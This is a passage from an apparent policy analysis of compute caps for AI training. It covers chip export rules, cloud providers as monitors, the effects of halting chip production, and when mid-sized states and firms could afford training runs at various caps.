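The rule could prevent much of Southeast Asia's planned data center growth. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data center project who estimates that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen". The manager, who spoke anonymously, says that some operators reserved about half of their planned power for Chinese clients. A property consultant who advises on sites in Johor, Malaysia's main data center hub, is less pessimistic and says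 that investors have become more selective but haven't left. Other late entrants may benefit at first from the capacity that Chinese customers give up, but they will have less to rent later if lenders stop financing new sites.

### Who can cut off a renter

A renter depends on the government of the country where the chips are, and that government can act quickly, as Malaysia's did in November. On 18 November, two days after the United States announced the rule, the trade minister said that Malaysian operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 24 November the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms, which it suspects of diverting chips. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centers not to host the seven firms, lease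 them space or provide them with services.

Customers can lose their chips this way even if no government has accused them of anything. One of the blacklisted firms, Speedmatrix, had reportedly been running Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba (Tan 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate with the United States, which was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026. Stan reports that the Commerce Department may also penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or new licence requirements. A state that rents chips in Malaysia therefore depends on US decisions as well as Malaysian ones.

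Singapore has also promised to act against companies that break its laws, and has asked Washington for "trusted access" for its own companies. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects the exemption for American companies to create a two-tier market in Singapore. More renters would then depend on providers that the US government can regulate directly.

A team can limit the damage from a host cutting off access by saving copies of its work elsewhere. For the 91-billion-parameter model that suits a 10^24 run, the parameters and other data needed to resume training take up at most 1.5 terabytes. Copying that much over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 20 minutes. The team then loses only the work since the last copy, though it has to find new chips. Many providers could supply enough for a 10^24 run, but few can spare the tens of thousands that a 10^26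 run needs.

### Cloud providers as monitors

The same dependence could help a treaty body enforce a cap, because cloud providers know who is renting their chips and for how long. Governments have already started asking for this information. A January 2026 rule requires exporters selling Nvidia's H200 to China to give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran (PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*). The November rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies in such countries to identify their end users (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). Garekar adds that data centers in Singapore will have to check who directly or indirectly owns each client. iNews24 reports that Malaysia is considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of advanced chips.

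A treaty body would also need to know the number of hours, since a cap limits the total number of operations and the US threshold limits only speed. A provider can calculate the most that a customer could have done:

maximum operations = chips × peak FLOP/s × hours × 3,600

With 8-bit numbers, an H100 would need at least 140,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations, the lowest cap. Renting 16 H100s for a year provides that many hours, and many ordinary businesses use at least that much to run finished models. Inspectors relying on billing records alone would therefore flag far too many customers. They would also need evidence of what the chips were doing, such as the regular bursts of traffic between servers that occur in training. At 10^26 FLOP, the minimum is 14 million H100-hours, which few customers reach, so billing records would be much more useful.

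A customer could also split its work among several providers, so that each would see only part of the total. To catch this, the treaty body would have to combine the providers' records and trace shell companies to their real owners. A late entrant that rents is still easier to hold to a cap than one with its own chips, because the treaty's members can tell their cloud companies to stop serving it even if it never signed the treaty.

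## What a halt to chip-factory expansion would do

Export controls and rental rules determine who can use chips, but they don't directly limit how many the world makes. Some plans for slowing AI would restrict production too. Governments could do this in three ways:

- They could forbid new factories while existing ones keep running and improving their chips.
- They could forbid new generations of chips, so that factories only make today's designs.
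- They could stop all production of AI chips.

These measures would have very different effects on the price of a training run at the cap.

### What existing proposals contain

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue, except at factories that inspectors can't track. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. The treaty's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, could also limit yearly output to allow "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion". The aim is to keep any member from building up spare capacity and then racing to superintelligence after it withdraws.

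Article VIII comes close to a ban on new generations of AI chips. It restricts research on better ways to make chips and on faster or more efficient designs. Because it covers research, not manufacturing, a factory could apparently still start making a chip that engineers had already designed.

Scher and colleagues also considered a ban on all new AI chips, in case monitoring proved impossible. Inspectors would still have to check that factories had closed or switched to other products, and the world would lose the benefit of new chips for permitted uses. If governments also scrapped the existing chips, a state that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. But Scher and colleagues doubt that this extra time would justify these measures.

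Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat a complete halt as a worst case. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several options, including watching for new factories, restricting their equipment, limiting the number of chips and verifiably closing factories. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, suggests considering limits on lithography and chip design, because cheaper hardware could eventually put dangerous training within reach of consumers. A limit on yearly output is the closest any of these plans comes to a ban on new factories.

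### How many chips there are

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's (*AI Chip Sales*). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running, assuming that owners take three months to install new chips.

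Makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, makers would sell about 33 million H100e in 2026, including 11 million in the last quarter, bringing the total to 53 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a 2.6-fold rise in capacity over a year, which leads to nearly the same total.

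Growth may be slowing, so the calculations below use a stock of 50 million H100e and output of 40 million a year.

### How the stock would change

The stock depends on how many chips fail and how many factories add:

stock next year = (1 − failure rate) × stock + output

The table assumes that 10% of chips fail each year. It also assumes that better designs raise output by 30% a year if no new factories are built, and that new factories raise it by 20% a year if there are no new chip generations. The 20% figure is about half the growth in shipments that JPMorgan expects for 2027.

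| Measure | Stock after 1 year (million H100e) | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new factories | 97 | 227 | 435 |
| No new generations | 93 | 196 | 333 |
| Neither, so output stays at 40 million | 85 | 145 | 193 |
| Replacement of failed chips only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| No production | 45 | 36 | 30 |

Even with output frozen, the stock would nearly quadruple in five years. It would stop growing when failures matched output, at 400 million H100e. Replacing the chips that fail in the current stock would take 5 million H100e a year, an eighth of current output. The optional limit in the draft treaty could therefore be much stricter than a ban on new factories, depending on how much "modest expansion" the Executive Council allowed.

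The effect of a freeze also depends on which factories it covers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor dies, limited AI-chip output in 2025. If governments froze only die factories, output could keep rising as memory makers expanded as planned, until dies ran short.

### How long chips would last

If production stopped, the time until half the chips had failed would be

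years = ln 2 / −ln(1 − failure rate)

| Basis for the failure rate | Failures per year | Years until half remain |
|---|---|---|
| University cluster that lost under 20% in six years | under 4% | more than 18 |
| Meta's Llama 3 records | 9% | 7.3 |
| Round figure used here | 10% | 6.6 |
| Average life of three years | 33% | 1.7 |

The university figure is weak evidence because it comes from an online comment that the blogger Goedecke quotes. Goedecke also points to Summit, an American supercomputer that ran more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and found no sign that its operators had to replace them all. Shilov, however, reports that an unnamed Google architect expects data-center GPUs to last only one to three years. Shilov warns that chips may fail more often after their first year, which would make Meta's 9% too low as the stock of chips ages.

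Owners often retire working chips because newer ones are more profitable to run. According to figures in Fortune (2026), an H100 earns $36,000 in its second year but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. If new generations stopped coming, owners would keep their chips until they broke and would have more reason to repair them, although the draft treaty would forbid salvaging parts from broken chips without permission.

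### What experience curves predict

An experience curve describes how the cost of making something falls with practice. Each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles, the cost of the next unit falls by a steady share:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

saving per doubling = 1 − 2^(−b)

The American engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. If each doubling saves 20%, a product that cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three.

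AI chips have roughly followed such a curve. Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 1.7 doublings. If speed per dollar grows 40% a year, the price of a unit of speed falls 29% a year, or about 18% per doubling of capacity. The fit is loose because prices include sellers' margins, and because a faster design both raises output in H100e and lowers the cost.

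While output grows steadily, an experience curve and a yearly trend give the same forecast. If expansion halted, the experience curve would forecast a slower fall in costs than the yearly trend, because each doubling of cumulative output would take longer than the last. At a constant 40 million H100e a year, cumulative output would double in 15 months, again in another two and a half years, and a third time in another five years.

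With no new factories, cumulative output in the example above would reach about 520 million H100e after five years. The experience curve predicts that speed would then be 48% cheaper. If designers instead kept improving chips at about 30% a year, the historical rate Epoch AI gives, speed would be 73% cheaper. Nobody can tell from the past few years which forecast is right, because output was growing quickly throughout.

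Under a ban on new chip generations, the only remaining savings would come from manufacturers getting better at making existing chips, and these savings are small. If the share of working B200 dies rose from 60% to 90%, and the share of working packages from 80% to 95%, this would save about $1,100 of the $6,400 production cost, or less than 3% of the chip's $40,000 price.

Competition could save buyers more, because rivals would have time to catch up with a chip design that no longer changed. A fall in Nvidia's margin on the chip to 50% would give a one-time saving of almost 40% on the owner's hourly cost.

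If AI-chip production stopped, manufacturers would gain no more experience making AI chips. Factories would still use some of the same processes to make phone processors, but skills in stacking and packaging high-bandwidth memory would probably fade. The first AI chips made after a long halt could therefore cost more than those made just before it.

### Higher prices without absolute scarcity

A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s, or one in every 17,000 H100 equivalents in the world. If production stopped and 10% of chips failed each year, 17 million H100 equivalents would remain after ten years, and the run would need one in 6,000 of them. It would take some 70 years for the world's stock to fall to the roughly 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

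A halt would therefore affect late entrants mainly through price. If total spending on chip rental stayed the same, the rent per chip would rise as the number of chips fell. Five years without production would leave 59% of the stock, so rents would be 1.7 times as high. If total spending also doubled, rents would be 3.4 times as high.

| Measure | 10^24 FLOP run after five years | 10^26 FLOP run after five years |
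|---|---|---|
| No halt, 40% improvement a year | $0.4 million | $39 million |
| No new factories | $0.6–1.1 million | $57–109 million |
| No new generations | $1.3–2.1 million | $127–211 million |
| No production, same total spending | $3.6 million | $357 million |
| No production, total spending doubles | $7.1 million | $713 million |

The figures in the first three rows assume that rents follow hardware costs, which didn't happen in 2026. With no new factories, demand could outgrow supply and keep rents well above those figures.

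A halt would raise training costs mostly by preventing price cuts. With total spending unchanged, a 10^24 run would cost about nine times as much after five years without production as it would without a halt. The shrinking stock of chips accounts for a factor of 1.7, and the lost hardware improvement for a factor of 5.4. A ban on new chip generations would therefore have much of the effect of a full stop, even if the world kept adding chips.

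One large producer outside the agreement could undo much of the halt's effect. Voronoi reports that Huawei shipped 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025. That was only 3% of world output, but enough for four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls advanced chips, factories and cloud access. That argument depends on China being in the coalition, which is the aim of the draft treaty.

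Higher prices would also make secret production more tempting. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a hidden factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today. They expect that to change if governments have to control weaker chips too, because simpler factories are easier to hide.

### Who would hold the remaining chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI says neoclouds are probably the most important of the other owners. If the shares haven't changed since then, the other owners hold about 14.5 million H100e, enough for 5,000 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at once.

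Ownership of existing chips would matter more without new production. In 2026, high chip rents encouraged companies to build new clusters, which helped bring rents down in November. If nobody could make more chips, large owners could keep rents high for years by holding chips back or using them for their own services. A single run at one of the lower caps is so small that a cloud company would have little commercial reason to refuse it. A run at 10^26 FLOP would need a large connected cluster, and few companies have one to spare.

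A halt would also preserve the current gap in computing capacity between countries. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies held the equivalent of 1.16 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computers abroad. Those chips are enough for 40 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, so China could easily accept a halt that shut out states with few chips of their own.

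Those states would have good reason to buy chips early. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips to hide some computing power from inspectors. At current output, buyers could receive another 20 million H100e during six months of negotiations, equal to 40% of the existing stock.

Under the draft treaty, members could normally get approval to sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries unless the members banned that too. A small state that entered late and wanted its own cluster might therefore have to join the treaty and accept the cap.

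### How many chips the cap would free

A training-compute cap would have the opposite effect, because leading developers could no longer use their chips for very large training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the computing capacity of the five largest developers at about 6.1 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, or 38% of the capacity then running. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing capacity for research and training, and the rest to run finished models.

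If the other four divided their chips in the same way, research and training took about 3.1 million H100e, or 19% of the world's running capacity. A cap would free only part of that capacity. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, and many experiments would be small enough to continue under it. If final runs took less than half of the research computing at all five developers, banning them outright would free less than 10% of the world's capacity.

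Companies would probably find other uses for these chips quickly. Even the full 3.1 million is less than makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, when demand was strong enough for rents to start rising. Developers who couldn't train larger models might also use more computing power to run existing ones longer on each problem. If chip output were still growing, a cap would probably lower rents for a few months at most. If production had stopped, freeing 19% of the chips would make up for about two years of failures.

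In the longer term, the cap could lower chip prices by reducing orders for new chips. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centers in 2026, partly because they expected better models to bring in more revenue. If a cap weakened that expectation, they might order less, leaving factories with spare capacity and a reason to cut prices. Late entrants would then pay less for each chip, unless governments had closed the factories.

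## When a capped run becomes affordable to mid-sized states and firms

A late entrant that can rent chips without restriction can already afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and many governments could pay for one of 10^25. A firm with $20 million to spend on a run of 10^26 probably won't be able to afford it until the mid-2030s. These estimates depend on how much of a budget goes to a single training team and what the team has to pay for besides the final run.

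### What governments have promised and spent

Several mid-sized governments and the European Union have set aside large sums for AI computing. The amounts below come from their own announcements, converted to dollars at approximate rates (₹90 per dollar for India).

| Government | Public money announced | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| India (2024) | $1.15 billion over five years | The whole IndiaAI Mission, including data, training courses and start-up funding |
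| Canada (2024) | $1.4 billion over five years | Public supercomputers, private data centers and help with renting |
| Brazil (2024) | $4 billion over four years | The whole national AI plan |
| South Korea (2025) | $1 billion | About 13,000 GPUs |
| United Kingdom (2025) | $1.3 billion | A twentyfold expansion of public AI computing by 2030 |
| European Union (2026) | $11.4 billion | Part of the cost of seven very large computing sites |

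Spending can lag far behind an announcement, as it has in India. The government's Press Information Bureau gives the Mission's budget as ₹10,372 crore (a crore is 10 million). By 9 February 2026, the agency that runs the Mission had received ₹401 crore (about $45 million), or 3.9% of the total, according to a parliamentary answer quoted on veda.ng, a personal website. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the year to March 2026, then cut its estimate to ₹800 crore. The government budgeted ₹1,000 crore (about $111 million) for the following year.

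The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, also says that more than ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies had been disbursed, which is more than the agency had received. The larger figure probably includes subsidies that the government had approved but not yet paid.

The EU's plan is much bigger and further from completion. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants private investors to add €20 billion to €10 billion of public money. Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips. The total is roughly $49,000 per chip, which is plausible for a chip with its server and a share of the building. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened in July. *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026) gives mid-2028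 as the target for opening the sites. If a single team had all of a site with 100,000 chips as fast as H100s, it could complete a 10^26 run in about a month.

The Gulf states fund much of their AI work through state-backed institutes and companies, so their budgets are harder to compare. Their models are better evidence of what they can afford. Training Abu Dhabi's Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that Saudi Aramco's Metabrain took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although it rates that estimate as imprecise.

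### How much computing one team can get

Public computing programmes usually divide their chips among many users. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that India had approved 9.3 million subsidized GPU-hours for 237 projects by August. The average project gets about 39,000 hours, one-eighteenth of what a 10^24 FLOP run needs on H100s at baseline utilization. If one team got all the hours on H100s, it could complete a run of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

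A few Indian developers get far more than the average. The start-up Sarvam reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Even at 25% utilization, those chips could perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Sarvam's allocation alone is nearly twice the total the government reported in August, so the official count probably leaves out some of the large model projects. The bill was ₹247 crore, about $27 million, according to press reports quoted by veda.ng. The government covered 40% through bonds that may convert into a 1% to 2% stake in the company.

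India lacks users more than it lacks chips. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which the programme had assigned 12,638 and users were running only 7,418, according to a letter reported in the Indian press. An official says in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that there is "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to let providers rent their chips to customers worldwide at commercial rates, which could help late entrants in other countries.

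It also plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 more GPUs and pass it on to Indian users. At the average winning bid of ₹115 an hour, that would cost about ₹1,007 crore a year, roughly the Mission's budget for the year to March 2027. The purchase would guarantee income for the providers but leave little money for anything else unless the budget grew.

The United Kingdom's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, which are about as fast as H100s. It could complete a 10^25 run in 54 days at baseline utilization, but other researchers would have to stop work during that time. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build national models with government help, and planned to drop the weaker ones after regular reviews. Concentrating support in this way can produce a capped run sooner than a larger programme that gives every university a small share.

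### What mid-sized firms can spend

Some private developers have raised as much as these governments have announced. In 2025, France's Mistral raised €1.7 billion, America's Reflection AI $2 billion, and Canada's Cohere $500 million. That money also has to pay for salaries, experiments and chips to serve customers, often for several years. But even a tenth of Cohere's round would be $50 million, more than twice the baseline price of a 10^25 run.

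Actual spending is a better guide than fundraising. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the listing documents to estimate how much of each company's research computing went into the final runs of released models. Over a year, MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs and Z.ai about $27 million. Either company could have paid for one 10^25 run at the baseline price, but not for a 10^26 run.

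### From the final run to the whole programme

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a cheap training run. DeepSeek's technical report puts its cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Of those hours, 119,000 went into teaching the model to handle longer texts, 5,000 into further training afterward, and the rest into the main phase of training. The run used about three times the lowest proposed cap, so it cost about $1.9 million per 10^24 operations. That is close to the $2.1 million baseline because DeepSeek's lower assumed rent made up for its lower utilization.

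The $5.6 million covers only part of the cost of developing the model. It is based on rent for the hours used, not the price of a cluster with 2,048 chips, and it leaves out salaries. DeepSeek's report also excludes earlier research and tests of designs, algorithms and data. A buyer who wanted to repeat the work would have to pay for at least some of these omitted items.

Cottier and colleagues (2024) published an early breakdown of these costs in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. For four large models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, they attributed 29% to 49% of the development cost to research staff, 47% to 67% to hardware and 2% to 6% to energy. Staff therefore added between 40% and almost 100% to the other costs. The staff figures include stock granted to employees, which is worth a great deal at a leading developer and much less at a government institute.

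Denain and Wu's newer estimates show how much computing goes into work other than the final runs:

| Developer | Research computing over a year | Share spent on final runs | Total for each dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The rest went into experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. If DeepSeek's final run made up a similar share, the research computing behind it would have cost $25 million to $58 million.

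A late entrant can copy methods that the leaders have already tested, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's larger share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo models. Epoch AI concludes that copying has not removed the cost of experiments for either company.

A cap might make copying easier, because leaders would stop moving on to larger runs and published methods for a run at the cap would accumulate each year. A state that wants one model also doesn't need to pay for the video products and future models in a company's research budget. A reasonable estimate is that a newcomer would spend between $2 and $4.40 on computing for each dollar of its final run. The low figure is a judgement, and the high one is MiniMax's.

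The next table starts from the most likely price for a competent new team, 1.6 times the baseline. It adds the cost of 20, 50 or 150 staff for a year, depending on the cap, at $300,000 each.

| Cap (FLOP) | Final run | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $3.4 million | $13–21 million |
| 10^25 | $34 million | $82–163 million |
| 10^26 | $337 million | $0.7–1.5 billion |

India could pay for the smallest programme with less than a fifth of one year of its Mission's budget. The middle programme would take most of that budget or exceed it. The programme at the highest cap would cost about as much as Canada, South Korea or the United Kingdom has announced for public computing over several years, and none of those countries is likely to spend all of that money on one model.

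### How long a buyer has to wait

If a run costs more than a buyer can spend, and the number of operations per dollar grows at a steady rate, the wait is

years = ln(cost / budget) / ln(1 + yearly gain)

The baseline price of a 10^26 run is $211 million. A buyer with $20 million could afford one in 5.9 years if operations per dollar grow 49% a year, or in 7.0 years if they double every 2.07 years (about 40% growth a year). If prices stay flat, $20 million will never be enough.

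The fixed delay that a cost multiplier m causes follows from the same formula:

extra years = ln(m) / ln(1 + yearly gain)

An obstacle that doubles the cost of a run delays a buyer by 1.7 years if hardware price-performance improves 49% a year, and by 4.2 years if it improves 18% a year.

The table shows the wait from December 2026 for a new team, using the final-run prices above. The last column applies a further multiplier of 3 for a restricted state without a chip industry. This multiplier already allows for some low utilization on Chinese chips, so the column is slightly pessimistic.

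| Cap (FLOP) | Budget for the final run | 49% a year | 40% a year | 18% a year | Flat prices | Restricted state, 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $5 million | now | now | now | now | 2.1 years |
| 10^24 | $20 million | now | now | now | now | now |
| 10^24 | $100 million | now | now | now | now | now |
| 10^25 | $5 million | 4.8 years | 5.7 years | 11.5 years | never | 8.9 years |
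| 10^25 | $20 million | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | never | 4.8 years |
| 10^25 | $100 million | now | now | now | now | now |
| 10^26 | $5 million | 10.6 years | 12.5 years | 25.4 years | never | 15.8 years |
| 10^26 | $20 million | 7.1 years | 8.4 years | 17.1 years | never | 11.7 years |
| 10^26 | $100 million | 3.0 years | 3.6 years | 7.3 years | never | 6.9 years |

On the 40% path, which fits the hardware record best, a new team with $20 million could pay for a 10^25 run in mid-2028 and a 10^26 run in 2035. If governments lowered the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 to offset better algorithms, such a team could afford a run at the cap about seven years sooner.

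Rents rose in 2026, unlike in any of these paths. If they stayed at the baseline until the end of 2028 and then fell at the same yearly rates, every wait in the table would be two years longer. Training with 8-bit numbers could cancel that delay for a team that can make it work, since halving the price saves 2.1 years at the 40% rate.

The wait is longer for a whole programme because salaries don't fall with the price of chips. Suppose a government has $50 million for a 10^25 programme at the high end of the range. Staff take $15 million, which leaves $35 million for computing that now costs $148 million. If computing per dollar rises 40% a year, the wait is 4.3 years. Applying the formula to the total cost, as if salaries fell too, would give 3.5 years. A government with less than $15 million could never pay for this programme, however cheap chips became.

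Subsidies shorten the wait, but only by a fixed amount. Sahdev (2026) objects in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that computing gets cheaper without public help, so a subsidy mostly buys "a few years of speed". The formula supports this. If the government pays 40% of the bill, as it reportedly did for Sarvam, the team can start 1.5 years earlier if operations per dollar grow 40% a year, or 3.1 years earlier if they grow 18%. Sahdev would rather spend the money on data in Indian languages, which other countries are unlikely to collect.

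The argument is weaker when rental prices are rising, because a team that waits may gain nothing. Sahdev also quotes a subsidized price of about ₹65 an hour, but veda.ng reports that this applies only to some entry-level chips. Indian providers' lowest bid for an H100 is about ₹140 ($1.56) an hour. At that price and baseline utilization, a 10^24 run still costs only $1.1 million, about half the baseline cost.

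A buyer who wants a particular ability instead of the largest permitted run may not have to wait as long. Pilz and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Hardware that provides 40% more computing per dollar each year would only have halved the cost in that time, so most of the saving must have come from better methods or better use of the chips.

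### Comparing the dates with forecasts of model counts

Forecasts of how many models will pass each threshold offer a rough check on these dates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that the world's total AI computing will grow 4.1-fold a year at the median. It assigns 40% of that computing to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It divides this training share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the paper's median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

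| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast has done reasonably well so far. It gives 23 models above 10^25 for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's records show 24. A later Epoch AI list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that may have passed it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more would probably pass it in the following months.

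Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method, based on spending on the largest run and the number of models near it in size. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. By 2030 it projects 235, with 61 in its cautious scenario and 528 in its aggressive one.

The forecasts are consistent with the projection that mid-sized developers are reaching 10^25 now. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, including Mistral, Z.ai and the small American start-up Inflection, as well as giants such as Google and Meta. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 40 new models above the threshold in 2027 and 48 in 2028, many of which could come from new developers.

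The forecasts are less informative about mid-sized buyers at 10^26. Kumar and Manning expect 81 models at that scale by the end of 2028, but on the 40% path a new team with $100 million for its final run couldn't afford one until mid-2030. Richer developers would have to train most of the 81. The forecast also depends on their spending. If operations per dollar grow 40% a year, spending has to grow almost threefold a year for total computing to grow 4.1-fold. Epoch AI's cautious scenario, in which spending on the largest clusters levels off, is a closer match for a world where a cap has removed the reason to build them.

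The number of developers matters more to a treaty's inspectors than the number of models. If each developer still accounted for about three models, 165 models above 10^25 would mean about 60 developers by the end of 2028. That estimate may be too high, because the largest companies release new models every year. But both forecasts rely on a database of widely used, highly cited or otherwise notable models, so they could miss a national model with few users.
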